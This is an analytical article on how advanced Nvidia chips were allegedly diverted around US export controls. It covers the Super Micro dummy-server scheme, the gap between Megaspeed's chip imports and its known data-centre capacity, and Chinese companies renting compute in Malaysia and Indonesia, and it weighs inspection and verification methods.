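In December 2025 BIS sent an officer to verify Company-1's purchases. Prosecutors say Sun and another broker prepared some of the August dummies for the visit. They unboxed the dummies, used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, stuck these on the dummies and their boxes, and repacked everything in Super Micro packaging. Surveillance cameras filmed them. EconoTimes dates the recording to 18 December, the day before the inspection.

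According to the allegations, Sun helped prepare the fakes, then introduced himself during the visit as "Michael", from Company-1's law firm, and answered the officer's questions.

The relabelling suggests that the two men expected the officer to compare serial numbers. Comparing them is a sensible check against a buyer who is short of machines and hopes nobody will notice, but a sticker can be moved from one machine to another, so a matching number shows only that someone had the sticker.

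### What exposed the scheme, and what Sun has admitted

Prosecutors haven't said publicly what first led them to Company-1. They have described encrypted-app messages in which the participants discussed quantities, delivery locations in China and how to hide the scheme from Super Micro's compliance staff. They also have the warehouse recording, though they haven't explained who ran the cameras or how investigators obtained the footage. Nobody has reported that either inspection caught the dummy servers, but the BIS officer's report isn't public, so the officer may well have noticed something.

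The dates suggest that an investigation was already under way when the inspection took place. The grand jury returned its indictment on 17 March 2026, less than three months later, which is very quick for a case covering two years of sales and several countries. BIS may have chosen to visit Company-1 because agents already suspected it. In that case, the inspection helped the investigators even if every dummy passed, because it led Sun to create evidence in front of a camera.

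The compliance staff who put shipments on hold seem to have suspected the right customer about a year before BIS visited. Their audits then wrongly cleared the customer, allegedly because a board member and a general manager at their own company were working against them. Rybicki, a lawyer quoted in Fortune (2026), said the compliance function apparently hadn't detected the scheme, which is a little unfair to those staff.

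No public observer is known to have noticed Company-1 before the indictment. Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, reports that the indictment dates the start of the scheme to around 2024. *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) puts it around October 2023, more than two years before the charges. The announcements name neither Company-1 nor any buyer in China, though investigators may have learned a good deal about the buyers from the messages about delivery locations.

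Sun is the only defendant who has been convicted. The court docket shows that he pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, which may be when the document was signed or filed. Three of the four counts he pleaded guilty to match the March indictment, and the fourth, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) and China Economic Review, concerns obstruction of justice.

 

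The agreement requires Sun to give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask for it. He is under home detention in New York, and the judge is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027. The published reports list his counts but not the facts he accepted, so it isn't clear whether he has admitted the allegations about the hair dryer or the message about 2,107 units.

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. The claims against both are still allegations, and no jury has heard the evidence.

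Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, said the company had been deceived, and its independent directors opened an investigation that includes its trade compliance programme. In an earlier export case, in 2006, the company pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai and paid a $150,000 fine. Gerut reports that prosecutors at the time called the penalties "sufficient to deter other companies from committing similar crimes".

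### Why a larger sample would not have helped

Suppose a buyer has secretly sent away a fraction *f* of its servers. An inspector picks *n* serial numbers at random from the seller's list and asks to see each machine. (Picking boxes from the warehouse floor wouldn't work, because a missing server has no box there to pick.) Each number has a chance of 1 − *f* of belonging to a server that is still present. The chance that all *n* are present is about (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of noticing a gap is about

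1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a tenth of the servers are missing and an inspector checks 30 serial numbers at random, the chance of finding at least one missing server is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. This makes sampling attractive to an inspector who has one afternoon to check a thousand servers.

Now suppose the buyer has replaced every missing server with a dummy, and a dummy passes inspection 95% of the time. Checking a number exposes the scheme only if it belongs to a missing server and the inspector recognises the dummy, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. With 30 numbers, the chance of detecting the scheme falls to 1 − 0.995^30, or about 14%. The inspector would have to examine about 630 machines to get back to 96%.

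| Servers missing | Machines examined | No dummies | 95% of dummies pass | 5% of dummies pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 96% | 14% | 95% |
| 10% | 100 | over 99.9% | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 630 | over 99.9% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 5% | 95% |
| 100% | 30 | 100% | 79% | over 99.9% |

Even the 95% column is probably too optimistic for large samples. The formula treats each dummy as an independent chance of detection, but dummies from one workshop look alike, so an inspector who accepts the first will probably accept the next. In the extreme case where either all of them pass or none do, the chance of noticing stays at about 5% whether the inspector looks at 30 machines or all 2,107.

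If prosecutors are right, something close to this happened in August 2025, when an audit of 2,107 units in three warehouses produced the wrong answer despite a larger sample than most inspectors could hope for. A reliable test on each machine matters far more than a larger sample. With most of the real servers gone, one good test on one randomly chosen machine would very likely have revealed the problem.

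### Tests that a dummy would fail

The simplest check is to switch the server on. Prosecutors describe the dummies as non-working, so they would have failed this check. A working server's management software can also display its serial number and list the chips inside, which the inspector can compare with Super Micro's and Nvidia's records. Power may be limited, because an ordinary wall socket can't supply an eight-chip server at full load and a warehouse may have few suitable connections. But the inspector only needs to start a few machines, one at a time, and not at full load. Opening the server's case would be quicker, though a more careful forger could fill it with parts that looked right.

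A cryptographic identity check is harder to fool. Recent Nvidia data-centre chips carry a secret key from the factory. The inspector's laptop sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the laptop uses Nvidia's certificate to confirm that the signature came from that particular chip. The key stays in the chip even if someone moves the sticker. The inspector has to connect directly to the machine in the room, because otherwise a chip in Shenzhen could answer over the internet. Software can run a similar check remotely, but that check alone doesn't show where the chip is.

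This would also have made the check depend less on the auditor's honesty. Super Micro's head office could have sent the random numbers and checked the replies itself, and a video of a warehouse would not have passed. A corrupt auditor could still have helped relay answers from servers elsewhere, so the company would have needed a second person on site whom the sales side hadn't chosen.

Unannounced visits would have made the deception harder to prepare. A hundred workers with forklifts need days of warning, and the alleged relabelling in December took place the day before the officer came. Super Micro could have written a right to visit at a few hours' notice into its sales contracts, and held back deliveries from any customer who refused. BIS would find this harder, since its officers need permission from the company and often from the host government, but BIS could at least keep the list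 of serial numbers secret until the officer arrived. Company-1 could still have used its own delivery papers, but it would have had to relabel dummies for every shipment, not just the one it expected the officer to check.

A buyer could still pass all these tests by keeping real servers on site until the inspector left and shipping them the next week. Repeat visits make that harder, because the servers have to be there each time. With 25 officers for the whole world, BIS can't make many repeat visits, so the companies that sold the machines would have to do most of them.

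## Import records against installed machines: the Megaspeed case

While BIS or a server maker can inspect a customer's servers, the public rarely can. But in some countries anyone can buy copies of a company's import records, add up the AI chips listed, and compare the total with an estimate of how many chips the company's known data centres could hold. If the total is higher, they can ask where the other chips are.

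Journalists used this method on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and published their results in October and December 2025. They had import figures before any prosecutor had charged anyone in the case, whereas in the other large cases the public learned about the buyers mainly from raids and charges.

### What a customs entry contains

Data firms such as ImportGenius and Big Trade Data collect customs entries from different countries and sell access to them. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) printed a Malaysian entry. On 27 June 2024, Aivres Systems of San Jose, California, sent servers worth $25,416,423 by air from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The importer was Speedmatrix, a subsidiary that Megaspeed had set up in Malaysia earlier that year. The entry's description included the server model and its Nvidia H800 chips, which by then required a licence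 for export to China. At the importer's address, reporters found a dilapidated storefront with a construction company's sign.

A search by product code could have missed this shipment because it was filed under 8471.80, for miscellaneous computer units, instead of the usual 8471.50. The description also includes "H800 80G MODULES*1", and software that read the 1 as a quantity would have counted a single chip. The entry as printed doesn't include the number of servers. Reuters later saw internal Megaspeed records listing 166 H800 units for $42 million, or about $253,000 each, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). At that price, the shipment was probably around 100 servers, or 800 chips.

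In December 2026, Malaysia's trade minister was still asking Washington for the names of Nvidia's customers. Journalists had found one of the largest in Malaysia's import records more than a year earlier. His officials could have compiled at least a partial list by searching the descriptions in those records for chip names.

Export entries can sometimes show the second journey too. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, which is roughly the price of one server. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents. No published entry shows Megaspeed sending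 chips to China.

### Why the two sides may not match

The calculation is simple:

unexplained chips = imported − installed − in storage − lawfully sold or moved elsewhere

Each term can be wrong.

| Error | Effect on the apparent gap | How it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Missing entries | Too small | The data firm has only some of a country's records |
| Duplicate entries | Too large | Servers enter Malaysia, then Indonesia, and a researcher counts both imports |
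| Misdeclared goods | Usually too small | An importer calls AI chips "adapters" |
| Stock awaiting installation | Too large | Servers arrive before the data centre has power for them |
| Unknown sites | Too large | The company rents space that nobody has linked to it |
| Lawful resale | Too large | The importer sells servers to another company that may have them |

The errors go both ways, so the number of smuggled chips could be higher or lower than the gap. A large, lasting gap is still a good reason to ask the company for an explanation, especially if it could easily give one.

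### A new company with $5.7 million in cash

Megaspeed began as the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company whose owners include the Chinese central government and several local governments. In 2023, 7Road sold its Singapore subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, also called Alice Huang. That November, her company sold it to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). Four days later, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner.

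The ownership matters because Megaspeed would have failed the headquarters test if its real parent was still in China. A perfect match between imports and installed machines would therefore not clear everyone involved. Nvidia told the Times that its compliance team had found no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS thinks the ultimate owners may have ties to China, and a human resources manager in Singapore told the Times that most of the directors were based there.

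Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. Over the next two years, it imported Nvidia hardware worth about 800 times as much. The Times couldn't find out where the money came from. The records Reuters saw list billions of dollars in refundable deposits from a Chinese-owned customer, which could account for much of the money.

### Adding up the imports

Using ImportGenius, the Times found that Speedmatrix had received more than 200 shipments, together worth nearly $2 billion, between June 2024 and June 2025. Most came from Aivres, which the corporate data firm WireScreen identifies as a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Legal experts told the Times that Aivres could buy Nvidia's chips freely because it is a California company and wasn't itself listed.

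Two months later, Bloomberg published a much higher total of at least $4.6 billion for about 136,000 chips that Megaspeed imported between its launch in 2023 and November 2025. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) explains that Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian records compiled by Big Trade Data. More than half the chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which came after the H100's and includes the B300 and GB300.

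Dates explain part of the difference. Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025 alone, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026), which cites Bloomberg's later work on Malaysian trade records. Bloomberg's December total of $4.6 billion already covered imports through November, so adding the $787 million would probably count those chips twice.

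That still leaves a difference of about $1.8 billion. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule, so most of the extra goods probably arrived within the period the Times covered. They may be recorded in Indonesian entries, or in Malaysian entries that only one of the databases had. At Bloomberg's average of about $34,000 a chip, the choice of database and countries changed the count by more than 50,000 chips.

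Many later documents repeat these totals without testing them. C4ADS takes the $4.6 billion figure from press reports, and a letter from Senator Cotton's office to Commerce Secretary Lutnick restates the Times' findings. Epoch AI, a research organisation, wrote more cautiously that Bloomberg's reporting "insinuates" a shortfall of tens of thousands of chips.

The internal records are a better check, because they come from the buyer. This table lists Speedmatrix's largest orders from Aivres, with eight chips counted for each server and 72 for each GB300 system:

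| Order | Value | Chips | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million | 18,896 | $30,600 |
| 1,088 H100 servers | $265 million | 8,704 | $30,400 |
| 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million | 17,984 | $30,400 |
| 818 H200 servers | $199 million | 6,544 | $30,400 |
| 249 GB300 systems | $804 million | 17,928 | $44,800 |

The deals in this table total about 70,000 chips and $2.4 billion, roughly half of Bloomberg's figures for each. Reuters listed only some of the largest deals and couldn't establish which ones went through. Bloomberg's total includes at least 68,000 Blackwell chips, but only the GB300s in this table are Blackwells. If Bloomberg is right, another 50,000 or so Blackwells came through orders that Reuters didn't list, possibly from other suppliers.

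The GB300 order is dated July 2025, a month after Nvidia says it blocked all sales and shipments to Megaspeed. The November import was about 98% of that order in both chips and dollars, so the imported chips were very likely the ones ordered in July. The GB300 was also new in the second half of 2025, so Aivres probably received the chips from Nvidia after the block began.

An Nvidia spokesman said the block was still in place and that Commerce had allowed the company to send parts and replacements to Megaspeed. A delivery of 17,544 new chips was almost certainly not spare parts. But a block in Nvidia's own order system would stop a sale by Aivres only if Nvidia knew who the customer was and told Aivres to refuse.

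### Could the known sites have powered 136,000 chips?

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*. With its share of the server's processors, fans and network cards, it needs about 1.25 kilowatts, and adding roughly an eighth for cooling brings that to 1.4. The same calculation for a B300 server, which draws about 14 kilowatts, gives 2 kilowatts a chip. Running all of Megaspeed's chips at once would therefore take:

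136,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 190 MW if they were all H100s

136,000 × 2 kW ≈ 270 MW if they were all B300s

If half the chips were of each type, the total would be about 230 MW. More than half were Blackwells, so the total is more likely to be in the upper part of the range. The estimate assumes that the import count is right and that every chip is installed and running near full load. Cooling may take more than an eighth in Malaysia's climate, but real workloads seldom keep every chip at its maximum.

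Several of Megaspeed's data-centre contracts are now public. Reuters found most of them in the internal records, and the Tom's Hardware article *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* gives the capacity at Bridge Data Centres.

| Malaysian site or contract | Power | Chips it could run | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | 68.4 MW | 34,000–49,000 | Bridge has since ended the contract and given the power to another customer |
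| YTL DC South | 96 MW | 48,000–69,000 | Seven-year agreement from May 2025; delivery unconfirmed |
| Computility Technology | 100 MW | 50,000–71,000 | Proposed in August 2025, for delivery during 2026 |
| GDS and Brightray Science | Not published | Unknown | Leases worth $66 million and $53 million |

Bridge's site could have run at most 49,000 chips, so a reporter who knew only about that site would have found a gap of at least 87,000 chips. Adding YTL brings the total to 164 MW, still less than 190 MW. The Computility site would close most or all of the gap, but it can't have held any chips in December 2025.

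The two smaller leases, with GDS and Brightray, make the comparison less certain because Reuters didn't report how long they run. At YTL's implied price of about $1.3 million per megawatt per year, their combined $119 million would rent about 13 MW for seven years or 90 MW for one. Megaspeed also had an Indonesian business. The known sites look too small for late 2025, but the power check alone can't establish that chips were missing.

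The YTL agreement also suggests an innocent explanation. Megaspeed rushed to buy chips before 15 May 2025, and in the same month it recorded an agreement for enough power to run 48,000 Blackwells. If the hall wasn't ready, Megaspeed would have had to store tens of thousands of chips in warehouses. That explanation was believable for a few months, but by December 2026 it would mean leaving billions of dollars' worth of chips idle for a year and a half while newer ones replaced them.

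If the chips were running in Malaysia, they would draw 190 to 270 MW, equivalent to 14% to 19% of the country's present data-centre capacity. Landlords and the power company could measure a load that large, so someone there should know about it. A public observer couldn't easily separate it from other tenants' use.

### What visitors found

A BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre at Sedenak Tech Park, in Johor, in September 2024, less than three months after the shipment the Times reported. Three people familiar with the inspection told the newspaper that officials were concerned because Nvidia equipment was still in boxes. Boxed servers are easy to ship elsewhere after an inspection, but a company still building its data centre will also have boxed equipment.

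The same three people said US officials then told Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia about their concerns. Singapore's government says it learned of the US interest in Megaspeed only in June 2025. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though the warning may have been vague or gone to a different agency.

Nvidia's inspections are the main evidence in Megaspeed's favour. In October 2025, Nvidia told the Times that its employees had visited that week, found no evidence of diversion and confirmed that Megaspeed was running "a small commercial cloud". Megaspeed is Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, so "small" is an odd description. In mid-November, Nvidia said the chips were "where they are supposed to be". By mid-December, it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again.

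Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips in the data centres, according to inventory details the company shared with US officials. Bloomberg had counted at least 68,000 in the import records, and most had arrived more than six months earlier. This comparison is stronger than the power check because it doesn't depend on assumptions about electricity. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected warehouses, but declined to say whether the chips there made up the difference.

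In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had undercounted the chips its partners sold to Megaspeed by 50,000 in the figure it gave US officials. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited also told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. The low count could be an honest mistake if partners like Aivres didn't report every sale. But if Nvidia's inspectors worked from the same count, they could have found every chip included in it without looking for the other 50,000.

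Early in 2026, Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary at the FBI's request to look for Nvidia chips. They found empty server racks and no chips, according to Soeriaatmadja (2026), in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*. This is closer to a physical gap between the records and the installed machines, though the racks could have been waiting for a delivery that never came. The internal records include an Indonesian project with 625 systems, but it isn't clear that those were ever meant for the raided site.

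There are also hints of a site in China. In a 2024 presentation, Megaspeed told investors that the largest computing cluster of any Nvidia cloud partner was in "a specific area", without saying where. Cryptopolitan reports that a Chinese company with the same branding as Megaspeed had advertised jobs near a Shanghai site for work on restricted Nvidia chips. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese firms later installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. That link doesn't establish that the chips came from Megaspeed, but matching serial numbers would.

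### The US inquiry and the Entity List

The November 2026 joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice gives the official account of what happened after the inquiry opened in 2024. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. After the end-use check with Singapore's police that month, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

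Other accounts of the handover differ. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Commerce investigators had spent months on the case when their work "came to a sudden halt". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, in late summer 2025 to ask whether the bureau had a role in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to a request from prosecutors.

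The pause may have had nothing to do with Teter's call, because prosecutors often ask other agencies to hold off so that two teams don't interview the same witnesses. The FBI's request to Indonesia suggests that the criminal investigation continued. But as of 11 November 2026, more than two years after the first inspection, there were no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia.

On 23 November, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS doesn't say in the rule that a diversion occurred. A committee of several departments can list a company on reasonable suspicion, without the proof a criminal court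 would need.

The timing of the listing is also poor evidence of what BIS had discovered. It came two weeks after the case became a political scandal, and after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that Megaspeed wasn't on the list. BIS had added no companies since October 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

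The listing may make the chips harder to count. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reported that DayOne, a data-centre operator, cut ties with Speedmatrix because of the listing. When an operator ends a contract, the customer has to move any servers it kept in the building, which makes an inspector's old list of locations less useful.

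### What Megaspeed and Nvidia say

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls and cooperated with US inspections. It has also hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance practices, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Counting the chips is the right response, but Megaspeed is paying for the count, so outsiders would need to know which list of chips the lawyers started from and how they tested the machines.

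Nvidia has given different explanations for blocking Megaspeed. In November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut the company off and was told no. Around August 2026, Teter reportedly told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity around Alice Huang, but the Times' investigation appeared four months after the block. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since described the block as voluntary, because Megaspeed wasn't on the Entity List and Nvidia had received no "is informed" letter about it.

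Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, changed his account within a week. In a written statement to two House committees on 1 December 2026, he said that "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge." His written statement for a Senate hearing on 3 December said only, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) noted that a later finding of diversion wouldn't necessarily contradict the second statement, which covers only what Huang believed at the time.

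Between the two statements, House members questioned Huang for 11 or 12 hours behind closed doors. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. Meeks didn't say that Huang had blamed Megaspeed for the diversion. The committee's Republican majority said Huang didn't know or couldn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or why it had stopped selling to the company.

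Two days later, Huang explained the block to the Senate. He said Nvidia's teams had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and reported no evidence of diversion, but had the impression that the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Teter then ordered the block, and Huang learned of it later. Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026) reports that Huang still insisted at the hearing that Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

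If inspectors couldn't look freely in the boxes, their failure to find diversion is much weaker evidence that none happened. Nvidia evidently took the problem seriously enough to stop selling to a customer worth billions. Yet four months later, it told the Times that it had found no evidence of diversion and didn't explain why Megaspeed's orders had stopped.

### Which record would settle it

The import records are good evidence that Megaspeed bought far more chips than anyone has publicly located, but they don't establish that any of those chips went to China. Nvidia's low count, the landlords who had no Megaspeed hardware and the empty racks in Indonesia make an innocent explanation for the gap less likely, though each of these findings could itself be innocent. Megaspeed may also have diverted some chips and still be storing or running most of the others.

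The most useful record would be a complete list of serial numbers for the servers that Aivres and any other suppliers shipped. Customs data has gaps, and Megaspeed's own inventory might omit the machines in question. Aivres is in California, so US investigators can compel it to produce its packing lists, and Nvidia can match the servers to their chips. Investigators may already have done this.

Someone would then have to find the machines. Inspectors could check the chips' cryptographic identities at every data centre and warehouse, on the same day if possible, so that nobody could move servers between sites between inspections. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software might help with machines whose operator agrees to run it.

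Proving diversion would take much less work than ruling it out. A single server in Shanghai with a serial number from the Speedmatrix shipments would show that at least one machine had gone there. Ruling out diversion would require accounting for nearly all of the 136,000 chips. If inspectors found 130,000 of them in Southeast Asia, the remaining 6,000 would still be worth about $200 million at Bloomberg's average price.

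## Who uses the chips after installation

Even if inspectors found all of Megaspeed's chips in Southeast Asia, they still wouldn't know who was using them. A developer in China can rent a server in Malaysia and train an AI model on it over the internet.

### Renting, breaking the rules and owning through a front

Three arrangements can look the same to a visitor in the server room:

- **Lawful rental.** A cloud company from outside China owns the chips and sells computing time to a Chinese customer. This generally needed no US licence before November 2026, and smaller rentals still don't.
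- **Rental that breaks an end-use rule.** The contract may be identical, but the operator knows that the customer is doing weapons work for the Chinese military, for example. Since November, renting a Chinese company a large amount of computing without a licence may also break the rules.
- **Ownership through a front company.** A Chinese company owns the chips through a firm that looks Malaysian or Singaporean. Under the 2023 headquarters test the seller needed a licence for the original sale, even if the chips never leave the building.

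Telling these apart requires the contract, the ownership records and some idea of the customer's work. The courts have said little about rental so far. US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip investigations by mid-November 2026, according to the Departments of Commerce and Justice, which described all six as smuggling cases.

### Alibaba's computing at Megaspeed

The Chinese technology company Alibaba made the largest documented rental through its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, which signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024. On 18 June that year, Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance, and Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes these details from Bloomberg, which used Singapore corporate records, customs data and a person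 close to Alibaba. That person said the payment was a deposit, which is normal for young cloud companies that wait for a guaranteed customer before buying chips.

The internal Megaspeed records that Reuters obtained list much larger sums. The entries for March 2025 show refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems, according to The Straits Times. Both deposits come to about $3.45 million per unit, which is close to the price of a 72-chip rack. If the units were racks of that size, the 615 would hold about 44,000 chips and the 440 about 32,000. Adding the two figures could double-count chips, since both entries amend the same agreement and one may have replaced the other.

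Two other agreements match Megaspeed's purchases exactly. One, for $445 million, covers 2,248 computing modules, and Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, had ordered 2,248 H200 servers. The other, for $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, due by the end of February 2026. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.) A GB300 rack runs at about 180 petaflops with the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, based on Nvidia's published speeds. Dividing 44,820 by 180 gives 249, the number of GB300 systems that Speedmatrix ordered in July 2025.

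Both matches are unlikely to be coincidences, so Megaspeed very probably bought those machines for Alibaba. But the matches don't show where the machines are now, and Reuters couldn't confirm who used all the equipment. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that the contracts in the records total US$13.3 billion. That total includes loans, deposits and overlapping transactions, so it isn't the value of the chips Alibaba rented.

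Some outsiders had named Alibaba much earlier. Nanos, Nishball and Patel called Alibaba Megaspeed's primary customer in *MegaSpeed*, an entry in a directory of cloud companies. They did so soon after The New York Times had investigated Megaspeed without mentioning the connection. They had been tracking the company's expansion across Malaysia but couldn't get access to its cloud service to test it.

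In *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, Cheong and Liang (2026) used corporate filings to follow the financing through the two companies' subsidiaries. Speedmatrix had pledged IT and network equipment to Apex as security under an agreement dated 18 June 2024, the day of the advance payment. A reporter could presumably have found the pledge that summer, but few people had reason to look up Speedmatrix then.

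The pledge also makes renting harder to distinguish from owning. Apex's deposits seem to have covered most or all of the cost of the hardware, and Apex could claim equipment if Speedmatrix broke the agreement. Lenders often take equipment as security without becoming its owner, so this arrangement doesn't make Speedmatrix a front company. But Apex would have carried much of an owner's usual financial risk.

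BIS added Apex to the Entity List at the same time as Megaspeed. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). The denial could be true even if Alibaba used every chip Megaspeed bought, as long as the chips stayed outside China.

### Hard drives in Malaysia

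In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The Wall Street Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) reported this, citing people involved and a corporate registry document, but did not name the company.

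The engineers carried the data because they expected an internet transfer to take months. This was plausible if they had a slow connection. Sending 80 terabytes takes 74 days at 100 megabits a second, but about 18 hours on a data-centre line at 10 gigabits a second. They had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program, because major changes would be difficult once the data was abroad.

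The Chinese company had used the same data centre in July 2024 through a Singapore subsidiary. Late that year, as Nvidia and its suppliers audited end users more strictly, the data centre asked the company to switch to a Malaysian entity, which both thought might attract less attention. The company then registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

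None of this establishes that the rental was illegal. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The ministry added that AI servers were not controlled goods in Malaysia at the time and that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions.

The user of a server can also change before anyone switches it on. Huang and Lin report that a Beijing technology company took over a lease for 200 AI servers that a Malaysian data centre had set aside for an American cloud company. An inspector with the original plans would have found the servers in the expected building and wrongly assumed they were for the American company.

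### A Shanghai company's chips in Jakarta

The Journal later traced a similar arrangement in Indonesia, this time naming the companies. Aivres, the Californian server maker that also supplied Megaspeed, sold 32 racks holding about 2,300 of Nvidia's GB200 chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Tom's Hardware reports that the user was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care, and that lawyers considered the arrangement legal.

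Tom's Hardware places the chips in Jakarta, and the arrangement makes sense only if they stayed there. PC Gamer, summarising the same investigation, wrote that they "made their way to China". It would be wrong to take that literally and add the 2,300 chips to a count of smuggled chips.

The Journal relied partly on unnamed sources for the Indosat sale, as it had for the hard drives. The Financial Times also cited people with direct knowledge when it reported that Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, were training models in Singapore and Malaysia. According to TechSpot, the two companies rented the computing capacity from non-Chinese operators.

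The computing power of INF Tech's racks is roughly eight times the threshold at which the November 2026 rule requires a licence. If the arrangement is still running, US officials may soon receive a licence application that describes it.

### What each party can see of a running job

| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Power, cooling, who enters the building | What the chips are calculating, and for whom |
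| Network carrier | Volume and timing of traffic, addresses at each end | Encrypted content, or data that someone carries in by hand |
| Cloud operator | Accounts, payments, chip hours, where users log in from | Its customers' own customers; often the contents of servers rented whole |
| Manufacturer | Repair requests, some software downloads | Who is using the chips, unless the operator runs the manufacturer's monitoring software |
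| Public | Buildings, cooling equipment, company registers | Almost anything about use |

A data center's landlord can sometimes guess from the power meter what kind of work a tenant's chips are doing. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for days or weeks, while a chatbot's load tends to rise and fall with its users' waking hours. If the 300 servers in Malaysia were eight-chip H100 machines, they would have drawn about 3 megawatts at full load. But a Malaysian university training a model of the same size would have produced much the same readings, so the meter alone would not have identified the user.

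The carrier would have had even less to notice. It might have spotted 80 terabytes arriving from Beijing over its network, but the data came by plane, and the finished model apparently went back the same way. Customers can also route their traffic through a server in a third country, so the carrier may not know where the person at the other end is.

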